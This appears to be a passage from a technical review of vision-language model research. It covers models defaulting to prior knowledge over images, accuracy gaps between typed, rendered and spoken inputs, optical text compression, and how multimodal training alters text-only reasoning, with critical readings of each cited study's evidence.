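Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. On a microscopy benchmark, this left 23% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions on which the text led every model to a wrong answer, so a model that still relies on the text will do worse than chance. The filtered score is useful for comparing models but is not a fair measure of how well they use images.

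### Three possible causes

A model that gives a five-legged dog four legs may have failed in different ways, which different experiments can tell apart.

| Cause | Experiment | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder missed the fifth leg | Train a probe on the encoder's output | The probe cannot detect the leg either |
| The leg is encoded but unused | Train the same probe, then strengthen the visual information inside the model | The probe succeeds, and the model's answer improves |
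| The question outweighed the image | Keep the image and change the wording | The answer changes |

Vo and colleagues trained probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The probes were right 95.26% of the time on the encoder's output, 91.24% after the connector and 89.08% at the language model's last layer. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, and it answered four, the usual number, for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

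The encoder therefore seems to detect the difference, but this does not prove that it counts legs. An image generator added the fifth leg, so the probe may have learned to recognise traces of the editing. Drawings of four or five rectangles avoid this problem, and the probe reached 99.42% on them. The full model reached only 65.52%, although it has no stored knowledge of how many rectangles to expect. So the model is also poor at turning visual information into a count.

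OpenAI's o4-mini behaved similarly. When Vo and colleagues gave it examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, the share of answers giving the animal's usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. Most of the answers were then neither the usual number nor the correct one.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examines a wider range of errors, using probes to check whether a model's internal state contained the relevant object and its colour, material or shape. It estimates that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for mistakes by the probes. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because a failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*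 (2026) points out.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether models could use the evidence if they attended to it more. In selected attention heads, the researchers doubled or tripled the weight on the image patches showing the counted parts, before the weights were rescaled to sum to one. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points across 14 open models, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. This supports the idea that models leave some evidence unused. But unless the intervention was too crude, too little attention to the right patches can explain only a small part of the 42-point drop.

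They also replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, which barely changed the results. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In these tests, the model apparently retrieves the usual count because it recognises the animal in the picture, not because the question names it. In Vo and colleagues' study, writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, so text still has some influence.

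A stronger conflict arises when the prompt contains text that contradicts the image. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that probes could read the content of both the text and the image from the model's internal state, so a failure to encode either one does not explain the drop in accuracy.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) notes that a model may fail to use a detail in an image simply because it favours one output, in which case correcting for that preference recovers the right answers. For example, a model could give "five" a higher score for five-legged dogs than for ordinary ones and still answer "four" every time.

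### When relying on prior knowledge makes sense

People also rely on expectations when what they see is unclear. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) describes research in which people weighted conflicting cues by their reliability, often almost as well as an ideal observer. If an image and a sentence give independent estimates with typical errors $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_T$, the ideal weight for the image is

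$$w_I = \frac{1/\sigma_I^2}{1/\sigma_I^2 + 1/\sigma_T^2}$$

An image whose errors are twice as large as the sentence's should therefore get a weight of 0.2.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six models with an image of a marker on a ruler and a sentence that gave a conflicting position. All six correctly gave the image more weight when it was more reliable. But the average weight they gave the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, compared with ideal weights of 0.15 to 0.54, and the models that were worst at reading the ruler were furthest below the ideal.

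The same reasoning could be used to defend the models' answers about five-legged dogs, since what a model extracts from a picture may be unclear even when the picture is clear to people. A probe that is right 95% of the time provides evidence of about 19 to 1. Five-legged dogs are much rarer than one in 20, so for an everyday photograph "four" would be more likely to be correct even when the probe indicates five.

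This defence would be more convincing if models changed their answers when the prior no longer applied. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and instructed them to count only what was visible. That warning makes a five-legged dog less improbable, so even moderately reliable visual evidence should outweigh the prior. But average accuracy on altered images rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

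## The same content given as text, as an image and as speech

When a model miscounts the legs in an altered picture, the cause could be the unusual content or the fact that the content arrived as an image. To isolate the effect of format, researchers keep the content fixed and change only how it enters the model. They type a maths problem, draw the same words on a blank canvas or read them aloud, and compare the model's accuracy $A$. The difference is the *format gap*:

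$$\Delta = A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image or speech}}$$

Other things can change along with the format. A problem shown as an image has a font, a size and a resolution, which plain text lacks. A model may also have trained on many scanned documents but few images of maths problems on a blank canvas, so a gap between its text and image results could come from the unfamiliar kind of image rather than from images in general.

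Changing the modality can also change the content. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in a question with pictures of what they mean. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one picture and by about 20 with more, and longer inputs alone did not explain the drop. But a photograph of a dog also shows a breed and a background, so the model has to work out which word the photograph replaces. Images of the written words avoid this problem.

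### Seven models and five ways to ask

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested GPT-5.2 and six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. Five are text-only and cover school maths, school science, graduate-level science, 57 academic subjects and Python programming. The researchers drew these questions in black on white images of 1,280 by 720 pixels. The other two benchmarks use real documents (pages of scientific papers and screenshots of Wikipedia).

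Each model received the questions in five ways:

- everything typed
- everything drawn
- the question drawn and the instruction typed
- an image, with a request to transcribe it and solve the problem in one response
- an image to transcribe, followed by a separate request to solve the typed transcript

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the benchmark of school maths problems, for all of these except the single-response version.

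| Model | Typed | Drawn | Drawn, with typed instruction | Solved from own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83% | 96.51% | 85.14% | 68.16% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30% | 95.30% | 95.22% | 94.47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07% | 94.92% | 4.47% | 96.13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56% | 30.71% | 39.58% | 94.77% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01% | 42.53% | 49.51% | 87.87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48% | 24.79% | 20.24% | 20.17% |
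| Pixtral-12B | 3.79% | 8.11% | 4.93% | 55.12% |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 62.85 points when the problems were images, while GPT-5.2 gained 0.68. The paper reports drops of more than 60 points for several models, but only Qwen3-VL-8B's was that large when both the instruction and the problem were images. The form of the instruction affected Qwen2.5-VL-32B far more than the form of the problem. It did well when both were images but failed almost completely when the instruction was typed and the problem was still an image.

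The gaps were mostly smaller on the other drawn benchmarks. On school science, the scores of six of the seven models changed by about three points or less, while Pixtral-12B's fell by 23.

### Reading the problem and solving it

A model could fail on a problem shown as an image because it misreads the words, or because it reads them correctly but solves the problem badly. Its transcript of the image helps to distinguish these causes, since a model that misreads the words should also fail when working from its own transcript. But Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B solved problems better from their own transcripts than from the original text, so they could read the images well enough. Across models and benchmarks, the share of wrongly transcribed words correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.24).

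Transcribing can also introduce new problems. GPT-5.2 did much worse with transcripts than with images, and three models scored zero on Python programming, where a transcript may lose the indentation that the code needs. Three models also scored exactly zero on maths when they had to transcribe and solve in one response, which suggests that they gave no usable answer, not that they were unable to do the maths.

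Oddly, transcripts often worked better than the original text. Pixtral-12B scored 3.79% on the original text and 55.12% on its transcript, which cannot contain more information about the problem. Its score on typed text must therefore understate what it can do. The inputs also weren't always identical. In the published examples of multiple-choice questions, the typed version includes an instruction to respond with just the letter, but the image version does not.

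### Shorter answers to images

One GSM8K problem asks how fast Marissa must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour overall, after walking 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second. When the problem was given as text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that the whole hike should take 12 / 4 = 3 hours. That leaves one hour for the last 6 miles, so she must walk at 6 miles per hour. When the problem was given as an image, the model answered "12" and showed no working.

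Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for typed input and 32 for images. Pixtral-12B's averaged 115 and 23. A model that writes out its steps can use each result in the next step, which it can't do when it answers at once. Sun and colleagues conclude that images make models less likely to reason, and that this causes most of the gap.

They also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type, though this is weaker evidence than the response lengths. GPT-5.2 proposed the categories and people reviewed them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on typed questions and 16.7% on drawn ones, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. The researchers infer that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact. This doesn't follow, because there were more errors on drawn questions, so a constant share means more factual and reasoning errors. People and GPT-5.2 also agreed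 only moderately on the categories (a kappa of 0.57), and the boundary between factual and reasoning errors was the most disputed.

*TokenSwap* also found smaller gaps in models trained to reason at length, but changing the prompt did not reduce the gap. This casts some doubt on Sun and colleagues' advice to ask explicitly for step-by-step reasoning about images. They leave the effect of other prompts to future work.

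### Training on the model's own reasoning

If short answers cause the gap, longer reasoning should close it. Sun and colleagues collected a model's own solutions to about 7,000 typed training problems, kept the correct ones and paired each with an image of its problem. They then trained the model to produce each solution from its image. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, and left the image encoder unchanged.

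Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on maths problems shown as images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, while its accuracy on those given as text stayed about the same. The improvement carried over to other subjects. After training on maths alone, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on questions from the 57 academic subjects shown as images rose from 33.93% to 68.00%.

Because the encoder did not change, its vectors must already have contained nearly everything the model needed to solve the problems, so lost information is an unlikely explanation for the original gap. But training only the encoder also raised accuracy to 85.29%, so the result doesn't show that the fault was in the language model. Training either part can apparently bring about the longer reasoning.

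Sun and colleagues did not measure internal states. The model might form similar vectors in its middle layers for typed and drawn versions of a problem, and the only difference might be whether it starts to reason. Nikankin and colleagues found mostly separate circuits for pictures and text, which suggests that the processing might instead differ throughout. Activation patching between the two versions could help decide this. Sun and colleagues also did each training run only once, and they acknowledge that their evidence does not fully establish the cause.

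### Fonts, resolution and real documents

Sun and colleagues found that changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. A handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, while a monospaced font and inverted colours had little effect. In *VTCBench*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the font hardly mattered. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find a fact in about 1,000 tokens of text rendered as an image, and its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points across four common printed fonts. The results are compatible if models have seen many printed fonts in training but little handwriting. Font size mattered in both studies. In *VTCBench*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B found the fact 73.64% of the time in 10-point text and every time in 20-point text.

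On real documents, the gap can reverse. GPT-5.2 answered 51.92% of questions about scientific papers correctly from typed text and 77.25% from images of the original pages. The four open models in this test also did better with images. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the many real documents in the models' training data.

Familiarity probably explains only part of the 25-point difference. According to the paper's appendix, the same GPT model scored 70.47% when the researchers drew the text in a plain style, so about 19 of those points did not depend on a realistic page. InternVL3-8B scored higher with the plain version (62.57%) than with the original pages (54.43%). Something about the typed version, perhaps its great length, may have lowered the scores.

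The Wikipedia results are weaker evidence because they come from only 100 questions, and in the published example, the screenshot and the typed passage have different wording. GPT-5.2's listed accuracy of 71.69% with everything in the image is identical to its score on another measure, which looks like a copying error. It scored 85.50% with a typed instruction and 97.50% with typed text.

### Long text in few visual tokens

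Some experimental language models receive all their text as images and learn by filling in hidden patches. They need no tokeniser, so the letters remain visible to them. More recent work uses images of text mainly to save tokens. The compression ratio is

$$r = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{N_{\text{visual}}}$$

where $N_{\text{text}}$ is the number of text tokens and $N_{\text{visual}}$ the number of visual tokens for the same words. Drawing text does not save anything by itself. For short questions, the images that Sun and colleagues used typically took 1.4 to 4.7 times as much computation as typed text. Saving tokens requires small print and an encoder that produces few vectors.

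Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, built such an encoder. It cuts an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and processes them in small neighbourhoods. It then merges every 16 vectors into one, leaving 256 visual tokens, which all attend to each other in a second network based on CLIP. A small language model turns the result back into text. An image of 512 by 512 pixels produces 64 visual tokens.

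This can work because a text token is one of about 129,000 vocabulary entries and so carries at most 17 bits, whereas a visual token is a vector of many numbers and can represent several words. The table shows the precision of the recovered text on English pages, with the compression ratio in brackets.

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | 100 visual tokens | 64 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 98.5% (6.7×) | 96.5% (10.5×) |
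| 900–1,000 | 14 | 96.8% (9.7×) | 85.9% (15.1×) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 87.1% (12.6×) | 59.1% (19.7×) |

Wei and colleagues suggest storing old parts of a conversation as images and shrinking the images over time, so that they lose detail as memories do. They concede that recovering the text is not enough to show that a model can work with it.

Some of the recovered text comes from guessing. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced words with absurd ones, and DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "Squeaker" as "Square". With 64 visual tokens, its precision fell from 88.0% on ordinary text to 19.8% on random letters, and with 256 it fell from 97.9% to 61.7%. PaddleOCR-v5, which separates recognising characters from interpreting language, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%.

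Liang and colleagues take this as proof that most of the reported accuracy comes from language rather than vision. But random letters are also harder to compress, because each one contains more information than a letter in an English word. Using knowledge of English to fill in blurred text is reasonable for ordinary prose but risky for names, serial numbers and misprints.

They also found that DeepSeek-OCR answered only about 20% of four-option questions about a page correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. This reveals little about compression, because the model scored 27.7% even when given the full text, and its developers had not trained it to follow instructions.

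Zhao and colleagues instead tested general vision-language models on images of text that used half as many tokens as the same text typed. Qwen3-VL-235B found literally stated facts 97.16% of the time in passages of 1,000 tokens and 81.34% in passages of 32,000. On questions that required an inference, such as concluding from "Katie is a vegan" that Katie cannot eat fish, it scored only 23.27% at 1,000 tokens, while the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 94.18% on typed text. Compression may not be the main reason for this gap, because the two models are different and Qwen3-VL-235B refused to answer more than 60% of such questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly as well on images as on typed text in a mixed version of the benchmark, which is better evidence because it compares the same model on both formats.

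*Glyph* (2025) reports an average compression ratio of 3.3 on one long-text benchmark, with a model that performs similarly to text-only models of its size. But Zhao and colleagues found that the model's performance depended heavily on how the rendered text looked. Its score on simple questions about a long conversation rose from 4.10 to 30.92 when they changed the background from green to white.

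Compressing text this way may not require an image. *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding* (Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) compared DeepSeek-OCR's encoder with methods that compress the text's embeddings directly. Averaging groups of embeddings, or compressing them with a learned network, recovered the text at least as well as the image encoder at every compression ratio. When the task was to predict further text, the image encoder did about as well as cutting off part of the text. If these results hold for larger models, the savings come from replacing tokens with vectors, not from turning the text into an image. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) uses a small language model to compress the text without an image.

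Researchers are still working on images of text. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) uses a language model as its image encoder. *VTC-R1* (2026) compresses a model's own long reasoning, and *AgentOCR*, by Feng, Yang and colleagues, stores an AI agent's past actions and observations as an image.

### Spoken questions

Speech usually takes up far more input positions than the same words in text, and it adds a voice, a speaking speed and background noise. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested four speech models on general knowledge and reasoning, and all four scored lower on spoken questions than on the same questions in text.

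Poor audio does not fully explain the gap. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), it persisted with clean recordings, with more time to think, and when a separate model did the reasoning while other components handled the sound. Models that produced speech directly tended to give fluent but wrong answers, while systems with a separate reasoning model made more consistency errors. The paper suggests that a voice assistant has to start talking quickly, but hard problems require a model to revise its work before it answers.

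Another possible cause is that speech and text lead to different internal states. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found a linear relationship between the size of the gap and the similarity of speech and text representations. Aligning individual speech and text tokens more closely could also raise accuracy. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model when its internal states for speech resembled those for typed input, and when its answers to spoken questions meant the same as its answers to typed ones. This substantially narrowed the gap, but the improvement alone doesn't show which reward mattered more.

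As its title indicates, *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* argues that speech and text can have similar representations without affecting the answer in the same way. This is compatible with the linear relationship, since similarity could help without guaranteeing the same result.

The newest results suggest that the gap between speech and text can become very small on easier tasks. TextPro-SLM-7B, from *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), had an average gap of 0.7%. Its developers made the speech input more like text while keeping information about intonation, and trained the model on less than 300 hours of audio. Every speech model they tested had a larger gap on tasks that required more reasoning.

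### Equal scores and equal answers

For the strongest models, the content of a short, clearly printed question matters much more than its format. GPT-5.2's scores on typed and fully drawn questions differed by less than three points on each of the four main drawn benchmarks. Before the extra training, format determined whether Qwen3-VL-8B solved most maths problems, although it could read them and was capable of solving them.

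A model can be equally accurate in both formats and still give different answers, because it may fail on different questions. GPT-5.2 got 4.17% of the typed maths problems wrong and 3.49% of the drawn ones. If none of these errors overlapped, it would have answered 7.66% of the problems correctly in only one format.

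## What multimodal training changes in the language model

Comparing typed and drawn questions shows how one finished model handles two formats. It doesn't show what image training did to the language model inside it, because every model in that comparison had already trained on images. To find that out, researchers keep the input as plain text and compare a language model before and after image training. If $M_0$ is the text-only model, $M_1$ the same model after image training, and $A$ the accuracy on a text-only test, the change is

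$$\Delta = A(M_1) - A(M_0)$$

Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 are such a matched pair because LLaVA-1.5's training started from Vicuna's weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose word ratings were compared in an earlier section, are not matched in this way.

The models in a matched pair differ in more than their exposure to images. Image training also adds text, in the captions, questions and answers that come with the images. Developers often add instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good replies. Molmo-7B-D, for example, had instruction tuning, but Qwen2-7B, the model it started from, did not. The extra training can also be very long, as it was for Qwen3-VL. A fair control would be a third model, $M_c$, that gets the same extra training with text in place of the images. The effect of the images would then be $A(M_1) - A(M_c)$. None of the released pairs in the studies below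 comes with such a model, so comparing them gives only suggestive evidence of what the images contributed.

### What text supplies beforehand

Image training builds on abilities the language model already has. For example, after its text training, GPT-J could write image captions when connected to an image encoder by only a linear map.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) investigates which kinds of text prepare a language model for image training. The researchers ran over 100 controlled experiments with models of five sizes, using 500,000 GPU-hours. They varied the pretraining text and then gave the models the usual image training. They conclude that text provides two separable kinds of preparation, one for perception and one for reasoning, which have different origins and grow differently with scale.

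A language model acquires its reasoning ability mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and this ability transfers to visual reasoning in general. This is plausible for a question such as how much taller one bar in a chart is than another, because the model has to subtract the heights supplied by the encoder, and it can learn subtraction from text. The researchers used their findings to design a pretraining text mixture for models that will later receive images, and tested it in a 1-trillion-token training run.

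A vision-language model's good score on visual reasoning can therefore come partly from training on code. This is another reason to compare the model with the language model it was built from. Two vision-language models trained on the same images could differ simply because one started from a language model trained on more mathematics.

### Knowing that a dog is a mammal and using it

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven matched pairs of text-only and vision-language models on their knowledge of categories. The questions came from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs that also lists the objects in each scene. A program turned the lists into sentences such as "There is a dog on a yellow surfing board", so that a text-only model could answer too. The researchers then replaced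 the object in each question with increasingly broad categories. "Are there any dogs?" became a question about canines, then mammals, vertebrates and animals.

Each question came with four others about things that were not in the scene, such as fruits. A model got credit only if it answered all five correctly. The answers were yes or no, so guessing would earn credit about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The test had 148,020 questions about 1,342 scenes.

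In six of the seven pairs, the vision-language model did better on the text-only test than the language model it was trained from. The exception was LLaVA-1.5, which did not beat Vicuna. Having seen the GQA questions in training does not explain the gains. Without the scene descriptions, the vision-language models answered only 49% to 60% of the original questions correctly, and guessing gives 50%. The clearest gains were also in Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL, which had not trained on GQA, while LLaVA-1.5 had.

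A model could improve on this test because it learned more about categories, or because it got better at using what it already knew. To check for new knowledge, Qin and colleagues first asked the models directly about 276 relations, with questions like "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" and the same kind of wrong alternatives. Except in one of the two Llama pairs, the models did about equally well before and after image training.

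They also compared the models' vectors for words. In the unembedding matrix at the model's output, the similarities between concepts correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 between the two models in each pair. Both models also matched WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into categories, about equally well (0.38 to 0.43). In the input embeddings, words had not moved closer to the names of their categories in any pair.

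The direct questions are the better evidence, because answering them involves the whole model. The two matrices sit at its input and output, and training could have changed knowledge in the layers between them without affecting either matrix. But most models already did well on the direct questions, so new knowledge could have raised their scores only slightly.

To see whether the vision-language version of Qwen2.5-7B uses the knowledge better, the researchers compared it with the original model on the scene questions. They measured how much closer the vector at "dog" in the description was to the vector at "mammals" in the question than to the vector at a wrong category. A larger difference was generally associated with correct answers, and in most layers this association was stronger in the vision-language model. In the final layer, that model also separated questions about true categories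 more cleanly from questions about wrong ones. The researchers had selected only questions whose correct answer was "no", so this separation was not just a difference between yes and no.

These measurements come from one pair, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they are not causal evidence. The link between closeness and correct answers also became much weaker when they used the average of the four wrong categories instead of the closest one. Image training includes many questions about scenes, so practice at this kind of task could have improved the models even if the pictures contributed nothing.

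The vision-language model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines. This hints that the pictures matter, but the data do not clearly show that visual similarity affects the vision-language model's accuracy more than the text-only model's. The effect was 0.52 for the vision-language model, with a standard error of 0.19, and 0.23 for the text-only model, with a standard error of 0.17, which is not significant. The difference between the two effects is 0.29, and its standard error would be about 0.25 if the estimates were independent.

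### Binding a colour to a shape

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) tested a different ability, finding information in a long text. The Qwen models were given up to 400 statements like "John lives in Mumbai" and an equal number like "Orange is liked by John", then asked where the person who likes oranges lives. Qwen3-8B averaged 48.2% and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 63.5%.

To answer, a model has to keep track of which name belongs to which city, which researchers call *binding*. A smaller example shows that it can do this in more than one way:

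- Context: red circle, green triangle, blue star
- Labels: triangle = item 5, star = item 2, circle = item 9
- Question: blue?

A model can bind by position. For example, it finds "blue" in the third pair of the context and separately finds "star" in the third pair. It then picks the label whose shape has the number 3, which gives item 2, without ever connecting the colour blue with the star itself.

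A model can also bind by content, which is called symbolic binding. It copies "blue" into the vector at "star" in the context, and from there to the label for the star. It then finds the label that carries "blue", which is again item 2. Both methods work on short lists, but binding by position may fail on longer ones because a model that has only handled eight pairs may be unable to represent "the twentieth pair". Matching by content doesn't depend on the length of the list.

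Buzeta and colleagues trained small 12-layer transformers on this task, using contexts of at most eight pairs. The table shows the models' average accuracy on text alone when tested on longer contexts.

| Training | Accuracy on longer contexts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% | 4.0 |
| Text, then text with filler tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 |
| Text, filler, images, then text again | 69.5% | 3.3 |
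| The same, with more filler at the end | 83.6% | 2.1 |

In the image stage, pictures of coloured shapes replaced the pairs of words in the context, while the labels and the question remained text. Each picture takes up as many as 196 positions, so image training also accustoms a model to long inputs. To test this simpler explanation, the researchers put 100 filler tokens between neighbouring pairs of words. The model could not attend to these tokens, but they pushed the pairs further apart.

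Buzeta and colleagues report that image training nearly doubled accuracy, from 37.2% to 69.5%. But according to their appendix, the model trained with filler tokens before it received any images, so 57.5% is a better baseline. The gain is then 12 points, only about one and a half times its standard error. The difference between the two models whose training ended with filler tokens is clearer, at 26 points, but the image-trained model had extra practice, including an auxiliary task of naming the shape that goes with a colour.

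The change in binding method is more convincing than the size of the accuracy gain. The evidence for it comes from activation patching with pairs of inputs in which binding by position and by content lead to different answers. In the last layer, the text-trained model relied almost entirely on position, while the image-trained model relied mainly on content and continued to do so after it returned to text. The model trained with filler tokens still relied mostly on position, although its accuracy was 20 points higher than with plain text. Accuracy on long contexts can therefore improve without a change in binding method.

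The researchers suggest that images discourage the use of positions because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture. They did not test this separately, and the model could in principle have counted pictures, since the context was still a sequence of pictures with one shape each. Another possible explanation is that an image encoder represents colour and shape in the same vectors, whereas in text they are separate tokens. Pictures may therefore favour binding by content because the encoder has already done part of the binding.

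The released Qwen models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, show a similar but less regular pattern. The last two columns give the strength of binding by content divided by the strength of binding by position.

| Generation | Accuracy, text-only | Accuracy, with image training | Ratio, text-only | Ratio, with image training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6% | 30.8% | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% | 1.22 | 1.28 |
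| Qwen3 | 48.2% | 63.5% | 1.82 | 2.46 |

Qwen3 had the largest increase in both accuracy and ratio. But Qwen2's accuracy hardly changed, even though its ratio rose more than Qwen2.5's. There are only three pairs, and the models in each pair also differ in their other training, so it remains uncertain whether the shift in binding caused the gains.

### Removing the text-minus-image direction

The studies of categories and binding compare two models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* instead removes something from a multimodal model and tests whether its reasoning about text suffers. The researchers average the model's vectors for text, average its vectors for images, and take the direction from one average to the other:

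$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{image}} \rVert}$$

They remove this direction at selected layers while the model processes a text-only question, completely in most models and partly in others. In the simple example from the section on combining images and text, the word "dog" was (0, 10, 1, 0) and a picture of a dog was (10, 0, 1, 0), where the first number stands for images, the second for text and the third for dogs. After complete removal, both become (5, 5, 1, 0), which erases the difference between text and image but keeps the information about dogs. If a real model gets worse at some task after the removal, it must have used this direction for more than marking the kind of input.

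The researchers compared tasks that invite a person to imagine a scene with tasks that need only rules. One spatial task, navigation, asks whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, and one rule-based task asks for the value of a Boolean expression such as "not (True and False)". In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on Boolean expressions by 5.6.

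Several controls indicate that this direction and this layer matter. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, nor did random directions scaled to remove as much from each vector. Removing the text-minus-image direction at layer 20 made almost no difference. Putting the removed part back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost in that run, but adding random directions of the same size recovered 6.8 points on average, which weakens this evidence.

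The drop of 27.6 points is also hard to interpret. Accuracy fell from 42.0% to 14.4% on yes-or-no questions, where a model that had only lost its ability to judge direction should score about 50% by guessing. Chameleon must have stopped giving usable answers or started to favour wrong ones, and the researchers acknowledge that changes in its pattern of answers explain part of such results. On a puzzle about who is lying, the removal raised accuracy by 24.7 points, apparently because the model had often failed to answer before.

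Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence. In a test of perspective taking, the model read a description and chose from four options where things would be for someone standing elsewhere. Removing the direction lowered its accuracy from 59.3% to 27.3% on easy questions and from 68.7% to 26.0% on hard ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model still answered nearly every question, so missing answers don't explain the drop. Removing random directions changed the scores by at most 4 points.

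### Whether image training created the structure

To find the source of the effect, the researchers applied each model's direction to a text-only model. Chameleon-7B's direction lowered LLaMA-7B's navigation score by only 2.0 points, so they concluded that multimodal training introduced the structure in Chameleon.

This conclusion is doubtful because Chameleon and LLaMA-7B were trained separately. Chameleon was trained on images from the start, so it has no text-only predecessor. Separately trained models generally use unrelated directions, so a direction from Chameleon should have little effect in LLaMA-7B even if LLaMA-7B has a similar structure along a different one.

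The Qwen comparison avoids this problem because each vision-language model was built from a text-only one. A direction from Qwen2.5-VL also impaired spatial reasoning in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, by 18.5 points more than it impaired the control task. The text-only model already used this direction, so the effect there did not come from image training.

The researchers also conclude that image training strengthened the structure, but there is less evidence for this. Removing the direction from Qwen3-VL-8B caused an extra loss on spatial tasks of about 34 points in the text-only Qwen3-8B and 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B itself. The effect was therefore no larger after image training, but it was more specific to spatial tasks. In the text-only model, the removal also lowered scores on every task by about 5 points, while in Qwen3-VL-8B it did not harm the control task. The effect was also easier to distinguish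 from that of random directions in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL than in smaller versions, but this compares model sizes rather than models before and after image training.

### Different models and different directions

The effect appears at different depths in models of several designs. "Extra loss" in the table is the loss on a spatial task minus any loss on a control task, in percentage points.

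| Model | How images enter | Layers | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Discrete codes | 5 | 33.2 |
| Emu3 | Discrete codes | 0–7 | 20.8 |
| Liquid | Discrete codes, added to a text-only model | 27 | 21.6 |
| BAGEL | Two paths | 21–27 | 16.8 |
| Janus-Pro | Two paths | 22–28 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Encoder and connector | 0–8 | 30.0 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers calculated the directions in different ways, removed different amounts, and used other tasks for Qwen3-VL. When they computed Qwen3-VL-8B's direction from real photographs instead of random pixels, its extra loss rose from 30.0 to 79.3 points. The effect also depends on the task. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the removal hardly affected the navigation task that it badly damaged in Chameleon-7B. In one test of the 32-billion-parameter version, navigation improved by 39.3 points.

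In the two-path models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, only the direction based on the image-generation vectors had a selective effect. The researchers suggest that learning to generate images concentrates spatial information in one direction, while the information from the understanding path is more mixed with other information. They note that only controlled training experiments could confirm this.

In Chameleon-30B, removing a text-minus-image direction in layers 12 to 23 lowered navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% and left Boolean expressions at about 55%. The researchers computed this direction from the model's internal states after passing whole images through its own image tokeniser, together with text. Seven earlier attempts had used the embedding table or artificial sequences and found a different direction, which had no selective effect. Those results made Chameleon-30B seem to be an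 exception, and the researchers initially concluded that the larger model had separated spatial reasoning from the difference between text and images.

This resolves the exception but complicates the main result. In Chameleon-7B, the same new method gave a direction nearly perpendicular to the original one, and removing it impaired navigation too. A third direction, computed from the difference between navigation and Boolean questions, was also nearly perpendicular to the original and had an effect of its own. Apparently, no single direction carries spatial reasoning in this model. Trying several constructions until one works also makes a positive result easier to get, although the researchers guarded against this with random directions and, for the models where they had to choose how much to remove, with questions they had set aside.

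### Why this does not show mental pictures

The researchers describe the models' reasoning as "vision-shaped" but explicitly leave open whether the models form anything like an image. Their experiments show that a model needs certain information to answer, but they provide little evidence about its format. For example, a model might need a list of coordinates to navigate, and such a list is not an image.

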